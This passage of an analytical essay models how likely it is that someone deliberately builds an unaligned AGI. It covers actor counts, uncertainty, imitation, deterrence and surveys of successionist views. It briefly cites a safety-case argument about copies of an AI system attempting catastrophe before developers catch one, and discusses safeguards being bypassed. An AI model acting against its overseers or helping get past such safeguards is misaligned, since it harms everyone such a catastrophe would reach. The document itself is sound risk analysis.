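These numbers are much smaller than most of those in the table because they leave out everyone who would never try. The probability p equals the proportion of capable actors who are motivated, multiplied by s. If one capable actor in 1,000 is motivated and s is 0.1, then p is 0.0001, and it takes about 30,000 capable actors to make one build near-certain.

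Confusing the number of capable actors with the number who would try can make the danger look too large or too small. If there are 10,000 capable actors but only one in 1,000 is motivated, about ten would try. With s at 0.1, the chance of a build is then 63 per cent, and near-certainty would take 29 such actors. Even if only one capable actor in 10,000 were motivated, a build would be near-certain once there were 30,000 capable actors, if success were assured.

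The chance of a build also depends on whether the number of motivated actors is known or only expected. Suppose there are 1,000 capable actors, each has a one in 200 chance of being motivated, and s is 0.5. On average five will be motivated, and exactly five would give a 97 per cent chance of a build. But the actual number could be two or eight, and allowing for this variation lowers the chance to 92 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 1,200 capable actors.

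An actor who fails may also try again, so s has to cover every attempt that actor makes in the period. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, one person who made 29 attempts would be as dangerous as 29 people who each made one. In practice, someone who failed for lack of skill would probably fail again for the same reason.

### The expected number of builds

Both ways of counting lead to the expected number of builds, usually written λ (lambda). It is n × p if one counts capable actors, and the number of motivated and capable actors multiplied by s if one counts only those. When each actor's chance is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the chance of at least one build is

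1 − e^(−λ)

At least one build becomes near-certain when there are enough actors to produce about three builds on average, which gives a 95 per cent chance. An expected number of 0.1 builds gives a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one, 1 gives 63 per cent, 2 gives 86 per cent, and about 4.6 gives 99 per cent.

The formula is convenient because it depends only on the total of the actors' chances. Thirty actors with a 10 per cent chance each and 3,000 actors with a 0.1 per cent chance each both have a λ of 3, and both make a build near-certain. The formula is less accurate when a few actors have a high chance of success. For one actor who is sure to succeed, λ is 1 and the formula gives 63 per cent instead of 100. For five actors with an even chance each, λ is 2.5 and it gives 92 per cent instead of 97. As long as the actors are independent, the formula never overestimates the chance of a build,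 so a λ of 3 is always enough to make one near-certain, and a smaller λ sometimes is too.

How much the risk falls when fewer actors can build AGI depends on how high λ already is. If λ is 0.1, halving the number of actors roughly halves the risk, from 9.5 per cent to 4.9. If λ is 6, halving the number of actors only lowers the risk from 99.8 per cent to 95.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, apply the same method to secret nuclear weapons programmes. They count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce nuclear fuel but have not built weapons, and give each a 0.5 per cent chance a year of secretly starting to, which makes 0.05 attempts a year. As a check, they look at the four clear clandestine programmes discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of these began before 1991, and the other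 two give a rate of 0.06 a year, close to the assumed 0.05.

They then allow for the chance of detection, which falls as AI makes a programme easier to hide. If AI progress levels off, they expect 0.17 undetected attempts over ten years, which gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one. If the technologies that help a secret programme, above all AI, double in capability every seven months, they expect 0.40, or a 33 per cent chance. If states also become bolder as detection gets worse, the expected number rises to 1.44 and the chance to 76 per cent. Even 1.44 is less than half the expected number (λ) that near-certainty requires.

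Allison and Herzog present their model as a way to compare policies rather than to predict the future, and they acknowledge that states do not make these decisions independently. They could compare their assumed rate with a historical record, but no such record exists for deliberate unaligned builds. AGI might also be within reach of far more than ten actors.

### Adding time

The risk implied by a p of 0.01 depends on whether it covers a year or a century, and Shah's comment doesn't specify a period. One solution is to give each actor an annual probability and calculate how the risk builds up. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) does this for biotechnology, which Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, considers a more urgent danger than superintelligence. The model covers people who could end civilization with an engineered plague and doesn't estimate how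 likely anyone is to build an AGI.

Suppose there are E such people, each with the same independent probability P of ending civilization each year. The chance that civilization survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(EP) years. With 1,000 people and a P of 0.001, the median is about eight months. With 10,000 people and a P of one in ten million, it is about 690 years.

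Sotos gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to cause the collapse, each with a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The median survival time is then 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it falls to 23 years.

At the median, the chance of collapse is only 50 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 4.3 times as long, so the 3,000 biologists would make collapse near-certain only after about 1,000 years. A claim that catastrophe is near-certain means very little without a deadline, because if E and P never change, any P above zero eventually leads to near-certainty. Ten people with a one in a million chance each a year would take about 300,000 years.

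In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) made an earlier argument of this kind to explain why astronomers have found so little evidence of alien civilizations. Cooper argued that any species advanced enough for space travel will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. To explain the lack of evidence, the probability of destruction must be much closer to 1 than the standard for "near-certain" used here. A λ of 3 would let one civilization in twenty survive. If a million civilizations had reached that stage, λ would have to be about 14 for the expected number of survivors to fall to one.

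Sotos also considers a much larger group, the about 180,000 scientists who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could create a plague that ended civilization, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low.

Civilization has now lasted eleven years since the end of that count. On those assumptions, it had about a 14 per cent chance of doing so, which is low but not remarkable. If P had been one in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in 400 million. So either far fewer than 180,000 people could have created such a plague, or each one's chance of doing so was not much above one in a million. Sotos concedes that scientific knowledge alone might not be enough, and offers a second count of 2,755 people and families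 with at least $1 billion to spend. At one in a million each, the median would be 251 years.

The paper treats a superintelligence as one more actor that might release a plague. Adding it to the 3,000 biologists shortens the median survival time by just 28 days if it is no more dangerous than one of them. Even if it were 100 times as dangerous, it would add no more risk than 100 extra biologists. This comparison is the basis for the paper's title, but it doesn't apply to the argument about cheap AGI, where AGI takes the place of the plague as the thing many people might be able to make.

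The number of capable people is also unlikely to stay the same. If it changes, λ is P multiplied by the total number of actor-years, where an actor-year is one actor being capable for one year. For 10,000 people with a P of one in ten million, the median was about 690 years when their number was fixed. If their number doubled every ten years, it would be about 56 years.

Falling costs could make the number of people able to build an AGI grow rapidly. Suppose ten actors are capable in the first year, the number doubles every year, and each actor has a 0.001 probability per year of building an unaligned AGI. If the number stayed at ten, a build would become near-certain (95 per cent) after about 300 years. With the doubling, the chance reaches 92 per cent after eight years and passes 95 per cent during the ninth, because each year adds slightly more actor-years than all the previous years combined.

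While the number of capable actors keeps doubling, even a large error in the annual probability per actor changes the date little. A probability ten times smaller delays near-certainty only from the ninth year to the twelfth, when there would be more than 20,000 capable actors. The error matters much more if the growth stops. With a steady 1,000 capable actors, a build becomes near-certain in about three years if the annual probability is 0.001, and in about thirty if it is 0.0001.

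## What changes when actors differ or influence each other

The calculations so far assumed that every capable actor has the same probability p of deliberately building an unaligned AGI, and that each decides independently. Dropping either assumption can greatly change the chance that someone builds one, even if the average p stays the same. Figures without a named source are again illustrative.

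The expected number of builds, λ, equals the chance of at least one build plus the average number of builds after the first. For 100 independent actors who each have a 1 per cent chance of building, λ is 1 and the chance of at least one build is 63 per cent, so the average number of later builds is 0.37. If builds tend to happen together and λ stays the same, the average number of later builds rises and the chance of at least one build falls.

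### Some actors are more willing than others

Suppose there are 100 capable actors with an average p of 1 per cent, but willingness to build is concentrated in fewer and fewer of them.

| Actors who might build | p for each of them | Chance of at least one build |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

For a given total of the actors' probabilities of building unaligned AGI, the chance that at least one builds it is higher when that total is concentrated in fewer actors, because fewer of the expected builds are duplicates. With two independent actors, the chance that both build is the product of their probabilities, and for a given total this product is largest when the two are equal. If one actor is certain to build and the other 99 never would, exactly one actor builds it.

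Differences between actors have little effect unless someone has a high p, because otherwise only the sum of the actors' chances matters. Sotos puts the threshold at about 0.1. In one example, if one of the 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars had a 15 per cent chance per year of ending civilization, instead of one in a million like the rest, the median survival time would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

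Nearly all of that drop comes from the higher total, since spreading the same total evenly over all 2,755 would give 4.5 years. But the example shows how easily someone could underestimate the average. A researcher who interviewed 100 of them at random, and judged each perfectly, would miss the dangerous one 96 per cent of the time and conclude that civilization had centuries left.

### People who acquire the ability in order to use it

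Willingness and ability may also be correlated. Bostrom and colleagues thought self-selection could skew a vote among capable actors, and the same self-selection would raise those actors' average p.

Suppose a million people could learn to build an AGI if they devoted themselves to it, and 1,000 of them do. Suppose also that 100 of the million would be willing to build an unaligned one. If willing people are just as likely as others to learn, the chance that at least one of them is among the 1,000 is about 10 per cent. If they are thirty times as likely, about three of them will be among the 1,000 on average, and the chance of at least one rises to 95 per cent, even though the number of capable people is the same.

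An earlier paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018), describes the limiting case. If even one person learns how to end civilization specifically in order to do it, the probability that they trigger the technology is 1, and civilization's expected survival time falls to zero. Sotos assumes that the technology never fails once someone triggers it. An AGI project can fail, so for such a person p would equal s, the probability that the project succeeds.

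Self-selection makes the most difference while building an AGI still takes years of effort. If anyone could do it over a weekend, all 100 willing people would be capable without any special effort. Selection can also lower the share of capable people who are willing, because laboratories and investors may turn away people who talk about replacing humanity, and someone who spends ten years acquiring the skills may lose the wish to use them for that purpose.

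### When nobody knows how willing people are

Now suppose that the actors all have the same p, but nobody knows its value. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1 per cent. It gives a 63 per cent chance that p is below 1 per cent and about a 5 per cent chance that p is above 3 per cent.

To find the chance that none of n actors builds, average (1 − p)^n over the possible values of p. The density of this distribution is 99(1 − p)^98, so the average is the integral of 99(1 − p)^(n + 98) from 0 to 1, which is

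99 / (99 + n)

For 299 actors, the chance that none builds is 99/398, or 25 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent. If p were known to be exactly 1 per cent, the chance of at least one build would be 95 per cent.

| Chance of at least one build | Actors needed if p is known to be 1% | Actors needed if p follows Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 99 |
| 95% | 299 | 1,881 |
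| 99% | 459 | 9,801 |

As a simple example, suppose all actors share the same probability p of building, which is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. With 299 actors, a build is almost certain if p is 2 per cent and impossible if it is zero, so the overall chance is about 50 per cent. Adding more actors barely changes this, because it mostly adds surplus builds beyond the first when p is 2 per cent and adds none when p is zero. If instead one actor is determined to build and 99 others are harmless, a build is certain. Differences between actors raise the chance of at least one build because they reduce the surplus. Uncertainty about a shared p lowers that chance because either several actors are likely to build or none will.

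Sotos overlooks this distinction in remarking that any spread of P around its mean would shorten civilization's survival, on the grounds that the exponent in the survival formula, (1 − P)^(Ey), is positive. The remark is true if P varies between actors and averages to that mean, but false if all actors share the same unknown P. When the exponent is large, lowering P by some amount helps survival more than raising it by the same amount hurts, so averaging over an uncertain P gives a better chance of survival than using its mean. In the example of the 3,000 biologists, if P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million a year, the mean is unchanged but the median survival time rises from 231 years to about 388.

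The uncertainty has this effect only to the extent that the actors share it. If p were drawn independently from Beta(1, 99) for each of the 299 actors, the high and low values would offset one another, and the chance that at least one actor builds unaligned AGI would again be 95 per cent.

Shared uncertainty also lets us learn from experience. If 100 actors have had their full opportunity to build and none has, the mean estimate of p for the next one falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is good evidence only about actors of the same kind, so the restraint of a hundred governments and large companies would be weak evidence about private individuals who became capable later.

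### Working in groups

Successionist builders might form teams, which would leave fewer actors but make each more able. Suppose thirty people would each have a 2 per cent chance of success alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 45 per cent. With three teams of ten, that chance rises to 88 per cent if each team has a 50 per cent chance of success, and falls to 27 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. Teaming up makes no difference if each team's chance is 18 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of its ten members would have succeeded separately.

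Pooling raises the risk most when no single person has enough money, hardware or skill, since thirty people with no chance alone could form three teams of ten that each have a real chance. But a larger team is also harder to keep secret. If each of ten members has a 5 per cent chance of informing the authorities, the project stays secret only 60 per cent of the time. Here the unilateralist's curse works against the builders, because any one member can stop the project. If each team would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of success, the risk of informing would cut that to 30 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the three teams succeeds would fall from 88 per cent to 66.

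### Imitation after a first attempt

If one unaligned AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, copies of it come too late to matter. Imitation makes it more likely that someone builds the first one only if people copy failed attempts or lesser successes, such as a system that does serious damage before someone shuts it down.

Research on aircraft hijacking suggests that failures may not attract imitators. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, describe Holden's study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, each successful one for extortion led to two, and unsuccessful hijackings led to none. In their own data on 826 attempts worldwide from 1947 to 1985, new attempts came faster after a cluster of successes but not after a cluster of attempts in general.

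A hijacking counted as a success if the hijackers reached their destination and escaped immediate arrest or death. By that definition, the attacks of 11 September 2001 failed. People who kill for attention or a cause may consider an attack a success even if they die in it, so mass killings are a useful comparison. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States incites at least 0.30 others, over a period of raised risk averaging 13 days.

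Lankford and Tomek found no contagion in the same data. *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* replies that there were more killings in the few days after an earlier one than their model predicts. Diouane and Silver (2026) report in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* that later studies with other methods have mostly found little or no short-term effect. They also cite research on copycat shooters, nearly 80 per cent of whom attacked more than a year after the attacker they imitated, with an average gap of about eight years. They suggest that the planning an attack requires makes quick contagion less likely. Building an AGI would probably take much more preparation than a shooting, so any imitators might also take years to appear.

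Suppose that an average of ten attempts to build unaligned AGI would arise independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If each failure inspired an average of 0.3 imitative attempts, and those could inspire others, the chance would rise to 74 per cent. But if the average of ten already included the imitators, as it might if someone had estimated it from past attempts, the chance would be about 61 per cent, because the attempts would be clustered.

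### Deterrence after a failed attempt

A failed attempt may instead alert the people who could prevent the next one. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, objects on these grounds to applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to many copies of an AI system that might each attempt a catastrophe. Since developers may observe a failure and react, the paper considers the probability that an attempt succeeds before they catch one.

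Suppose each human attempt to build unaligned AGI has a 10 per cent chance of success, a 30 per cent chance of discovery, and a 60 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. Suppose the attempts come one after another, and the first discovery leads to a crackdown that stops everyone else. Then the chance that anyone ever succeeds is at most 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent, however many people would have tried. Without the crackdown, 29 attempts would be enough to raise that chance above 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent despite the crackdown, each attempt would have to be at least 19 times as likely to succeed as to be discovered.

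This depends on the authorities having time to react. If ten teams were already at work when the authorities discovered the first, and all ten completed their attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 per cent. A weaker crackdown might only cause delay. If it cut each later attempt's chance of success to 2 per cent, 149 more attempts would still make it nearly certain that at least one would succeed.

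Hijackers did respond to the risk of capture. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* found that higher chances of capture and imprisonment, and longer sentences, were associated with significantly fewer hijackings. Dugan and colleagues report Landes's estimate that, without compulsory screening and the higher chance of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that occurred.

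It is less clear whether people with a cause respond in the same way. Dugan and colleagues found that the measures of early 1973, which included metal detectors and police at American airports, produced a statistically significant fall in non-terrorist hijackings but not in terrorist ones. Their estimates correspond to a fall of about 63 per cent in the rate of non-terrorist attempts and 47 per cent in the rate of terrorist attempts. With only 123 terrorist cases, the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance, so the data don't show that terrorists were impossible to deter.

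The threat of prison would mainly deter successionist builders who thought they might fail, since those who expected to succeed would expect nobody to be left to punish them. Measures that make failure more likely would work on both groups, provided the builders could not get around them.

### Shared beliefs and shared safeguards

Actors' motives can rise and fall together if they come from the same ideology. If successionism gains followers, the average p rises and so does the risk. For a given average p, however, uncertainty about whether the ideology will flourish or collapse makes it less likely that anyone builds unaligned AGI, for the same reason as any other shared uncertainty.

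Swings in the ideology's support reduce the chance of a build more when they last longer. With 100 actors over ten years and an average p of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 63 per cent if p is steady. If the ideology is equally likely to collapse for good, leaving p at zero, or flourish for good, doubling p, the chance is 43 per cent. If it flourishes or collapses afresh each year, the chance is 61 per cent, almost as high as with steady support, because the high and low years largely cancel out.

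Ideologically motivated attacks cluster. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) cites evidence that attacks by the FMLN in El Salvador and ETA in Spain, two groups with different histories and aims, clustered similarly in time and space. Clusters can form because one attack inspires another or because the same conditions provoke several. *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (2013) fitted a model that allows for both and found that contagion plays a part, but correlated changes in the background rate are also important.

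Attackers' own messages provide more direct evidence of copying. *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) traced links between the manifestos, livestreams and other messages of far-right attackers in five countries. The links show that attackers borrow from one another, but not that the later attackers would otherwise have refrained from violence. Most violent events don't produce a measurable response even among sympathisers. *Triggered* (2026) found significant changes in activity on the extremist forum Stormfront after only 9 of 36 events. The largest change followed a shooting in Oakland four days after the murder of George Floyd, and the method could not separate the effects of the two events.

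Builders can also share a safeguard. Suppose fifteen builders would all succeed if nothing stopped them. If each faces a separate safeguard with an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one gets through is 96 per cent. If they all face one safeguard with the same 80 per cent chance of working, and it stops either everyone or no one, the chance is 20 per cent. The expected number of builds is three in both cases, but with the shared safeguard there are either fifteen builds or none.

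Shared safeguards therefore lower the chance of a first build, but they have to last. A safeguard with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 95 per cent chance of failing within 59 years. Separate safeguards can also have the same weakness. If one builder found a way past them and published it, the other fourteen could use it.

### What "near-certain" can mean

Calling a build near-certain is a claim about the actors and, when p is unknown, also about how much anyone knows. In the Beta example with 299 actors, there is a 37 per cent chance that p is high enough to make a build near-certain, and the overall chance of a build is 75 per cent. Quoting only the 37 per cent figure could make the danger seem remote, while assuming that p equals its mean could make a build seem practically inevitable.

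The Beta example also assumes a fairly narrow range for p. If p could instead be anywhere from one in a million to one in 100, with each tenfold range equally likely, its mean would be about 0.11 per cent. About 2,760 actors would make a build near-certain if p were known to equal that mean, but with the uncertainty it takes nearly 600,000. With 10,000 actors, the chance of a build is 56 per cent, and each tenfold increase in the number of actors adds about 25 points until the chance approaches 100 per cent. Better evidence about p could change the estimate much more than a more exact count of the actors.

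The formula may also be wrong for the situation. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They were writing about calculations that make a catastrophe look extremely unlikely, such as those for the Large Hadron Collider, but the point applies equally to calculations that make one look inevitable. Suppose a model gives a 99.9 per cent chance that someone builds unaligned AGI, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its assumptions are badly wrong, in which case the true figure is 30 per cent. The overall chance then falls to about 93 per cent.

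Increasing the number of actors does not remove doubts that apply to all of them at once. Anyone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that no capable actor would ever deliberately build an unaligned AGI, or that a common safeguard would stop all of them, should put the chance that someone deliberately builds one at no more than 90 per cent, whether there are a thousand capable actors or a billion.

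## How many people would want to do it

Some people doubt that anyone capable of building an unaligned AGI would want to. The usual answer is that the world contains people of every kind, so somebody is bound to want to. Whether this answer is good enough depends on how many people could build one, and on how closely successionists resemble the destructive people it usually refers to.

### The apocalyptic residual

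The best-known estimate comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about inventions that could destroy the civilization that makes them. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear bomb with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom calls actors who would destroy civilization even if they would lose a great deal themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

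Bostrom supports this by claiming that however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating an action is, some fraction of humanity would choose it. This is too strong as stated, because if each person had a one in a trillion chance of choosing some act, the chance that anyone alive would choose it would be less than 1 per cent. The claim is more convincing when applied to destroying cities, because people already commit murder for most of the motives on Bostrom's list, and after the first bomb everybody would know the option existed.

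The fraction of people who are motivated can be above zero and still be too small to matter. If one person in a million is motivated and 300 people drawn at random become capable, the chance that any of them is motivated is about 0.03 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, about one person in 100 would have to be motivated. Bostrom makes the same point about nuclear war, arguing that it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a first strike if only one in a million would choose to. The residual becomes dangerous when so many people have the means that some of them belong to it.

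Bostrom also argues that shrinking the residual would do little good. Halving it might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. One weapon might let an average person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilization might take thousands of attackers or just one. The range from a million deaths to eight billion covers about four tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers is about three-tenths of a step, so if each step is equally likely, it makes a difference in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

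This reasoning does not apply when few actors are capable. According to the fourth step of the argument about cheap AGI, one unaligned AGI is enough, so only one builder is ever needed. If 300 actors are capable and one in 10,000 is motivated, halving the motivated fraction almost exactly halves the risk. The reduction would be small only if many actors were already both motivated and capable.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the residual, and warns against treating it as a fixed list of people. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction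 of the residual in this way. If so, a worldwide surveillance system meant to catch members of the residual could create more of them. Ćirković also thinks that even an easy-to-use technology would probably require some minimum number of people working together.

A novel is weak evidence about how people become radicalised, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. But the residual can surely grow or shrink, so the fraction of people motivated to build unaligned AGI may be different by the time AGI becomes cheap. Ye Wenjie's main collaborator, an American billionaire converted by radical environmentalism, is a closer match for a successionist builder than she is, because he has strong convictions and a great deal of money, and isn't motivated by revenge.

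The economist Robin Hanson gives another reason for scepticism in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 response on Overcoming Bias. He doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he has seen no data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that a lone person can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

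These claims about individuals' ability to kill affect what we can infer from history about how many people want to. If individuals had become far more able to kill and mass killing had not increased, that would suggest that very few people want to commit it. If their ability has hardly changed, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence either way, because people who would have caused one never had the chance.

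### Why successionists may be different

Members of Bostrom's residual either want a catastrophe or don't mind causing one. A successionist builder would believe the act was good and might not wish anybody harm. Sutton's comparison of making an AI to having a child suggests how such a builder might feel. He asks whether a parent would want a button to switch the child off if it did the wrong thing. The comparison appears in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price on the "cheerful apocalyptics" of AI. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises the essay.

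For someone who thinks this way, leaving out the controls is a form of respect. Skipping the work of alignment is enough to produce an unaligned AGI, so such a person could build one with kind intentions and a clear conscience. They might not feel the horror that stops most people from planting a bomb.

Successionists are also more likely to have the skills to build AGI than Bostrom's extortionists and deluded loners, who could come from any part of the population. The best-known advocates of succession include computer scientists, a roboticist and a physicist. Such a correlation between willingness and ability can make it much more likely that someone will build unaligned AGI, even if the number of capable actors stays the same.

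On the other hand, many successionists would not accept just any successor. Faggella wants a worthy one, and in an interview with the NonZero Newsletter he also discussed kinds of succession to avoid. An AGI that a small team built cheaply and in secret, without finding out what it valued, would be a poor candidate. A successionist who wants a worthy successor would therefore have reason to oppose most of the projects that the argument is about.

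A nihilist would have no such scruples, but some other members of the residual might prefer bombs to AGI. An extortionist can profit from a threat only while they can still call it off, so finishing an uncontrollable AGI would defeat the purpose. Truthdig also distinguishes people who want AI to replace humanity from philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want humanity to disappear so that there are no more creatures like us. A pessimist who thinks conscious life is a misfortune might regard an AGI that filled the galaxy with new minds as the worst possible outcome.

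Bostrom's figure of one in a million is therefore a poor estimate for successionists. The fraction of capable actors who would build an unaligned AGI for the sake of a successor could be much higher or much lower.

### Who holds the view

The most visible successionists are those who attend Faggella's "Worthy Successor" symposiums. About 100 people came to one in a San Francisco mansion (Today's General Counsel, *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, 2025). Vox reports that the guests at the New York event in September 2025 included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI should be just a tool for people. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. If that is true, successionism is rare but has some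 well-placed supporters.

Attendance did not imply agreement, since both Carson and Vox's reporter were there. Even the sympathetic guests wanted different things. One biologist hoped that a select group would merge with AI and evolve along with it. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he told Vox, "I'm okay with it." He has scarce skills and accepts the outcome, but accepting it is very different from working to bring it about.

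Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the number of people who think humanity should get out of AI's way "is small", but that they hold very influential positions. The headline of Landymore's summary, that top figures are "secretly hoping" for humanity's end, overstates the views of the people in it. Sutton speaks openly, and says only that it would be OK for humanity to go if humanity really were holding the universe back.

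Lanier's point about influence matters more than the headline. An employee who favours succession would need colleagues and managers to go along with training an AGI, but the head of a company might not. Landymore repeats physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. If only a dozen organisations could build an AGI, one leader with that opinion would be about 8 per cent of their leaders. But expressing an opinion at a party is not evidence that someone would direct a company to build an unaligned AGI.

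Several people have also reported what they hear from those who work on AI. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a smaller group with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to a future run by AIs or would prefer one. Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but does not think this view is common. The commenter on Bergal's post who counted "2 in 2" had met two people eager to build AGI, but listeners are more likely to remember people with startling opinions.

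This evidence can't be used to work out what fraction of people in similar positions are successionists, because nobody knows how many disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 AI researchers and that all 100 guests in San Francisco were researchers and convinced successionists. Successionists would make up 0.1 per cent of the field if no other researcher agreed with them, and 1 per cent if nine others agreed for every guest.

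A much larger figure has circulated since November 2026. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with even more support inside the AI companies. The estimate does not measure willingness to build an unaligned AI, because handoverists want an aligned AI to govern a humanity that survives. If 30 per cent of capable actors did want to build an unaligned one and were sure to succeed, a pool of nine capable actors would be enough to make a deliberate build near-certain. The estimate is also an impression from someone new to the community, as Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before publishing it.

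### What surveys can detect

Pollsters and researchers who survey opinion on AI mostly ask about risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The answers show what people fear, but a successionist could agree that the threat is real and not be troubled by it.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, came closer by asking just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies regard as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, and 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. The 41 per cent who didn't reject a world run by AI may include some who were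 unsure. Even those who welcomed such a world were not endorsing humanity's replacement, because the question was about living in it.

A poll that asked about replacement directly could show how many people approve of it, but not how many would carry it out. Suppose 2,000 people, chosen at random and answering honestly, all said they would never build an unaligned AGI. The share of people who would build one could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, because at that rate a random sample of 2,000 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. That share of the world's eight billion people is 12 million.

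A few yes answers would also be hard to interpret, because some people answer any poll carelessly or as a joke. If 1 per cent of respondents said yes for those reasons and one in 10,000 meant it, the false answers would outnumber the sincere ones by 100 to 1. A survey of AI researchers would be more useful than one of the general public, because more researchers might one day be able to act on their answers, but it would have the same two problems.

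### Whether the view will spread

Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionism relieves the discomfort of people who build AI. If so, successionism may well gain followers. Most of these people know the basic arguments that AI could be disastrous, but also want to see themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, fear extinction, want to be on the winning side, and have learned from the past few centuries to equate progress with improvement. Successionism offers relief from all of this by making the builder a hero on the right side of history and promising a good future.

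Kulveit thinks people will assemble successionism from existing ideas and attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty, arguments against racism and speciesism that can extend to machines, the comparison of AIs to children, and claims to know where history is going. The pressure to adopt it should be strongest among people close to the development of AGI, and should grow as AGI approaches. If so, successionism will be most common among the people best able to act on it, and at the time when they can.

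But people can relieve the same discomfort in other ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is not so high or that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first. Kulveit expects successionism to be less common than these beliefs. A belief that makes someone more comfortable with an ordinary job at an AI company also gives them no reason to leave and start a secret project. Kulveit describes a mechanism and gives examples, but doesn't measure how fast successionism is spreading. Someone could similarly explain fear of AI as the thrill of possessing a terrible secret, but that would not show how many people are afraid.

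*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* suggests why ideologies of this kind might have been rare in the past. In the 1850s, many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa killed their cattle to obey a prophecy, and a famine followed. The paper argues that a belief that kills its holders stops spreading, so the harmful ideologies that persist tend to be ones that lead a group to attack outsiders. This limit may fail when ideas can also spread and change among AI systems, just as a virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another it infects only occasionally. Kulveit thinks that AI systems already pass on milder ideas related to successionism, such as talk of partnership between people and machines.

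Even among people, the limit may not give much protection. The prophecy ruined its believers quickly, but successionism does its believers almost no harm until somebody builds the successor. It could become popular before then, and by the time it did any harm, it would be too late for others to learn from the example.

### Groups that have tried

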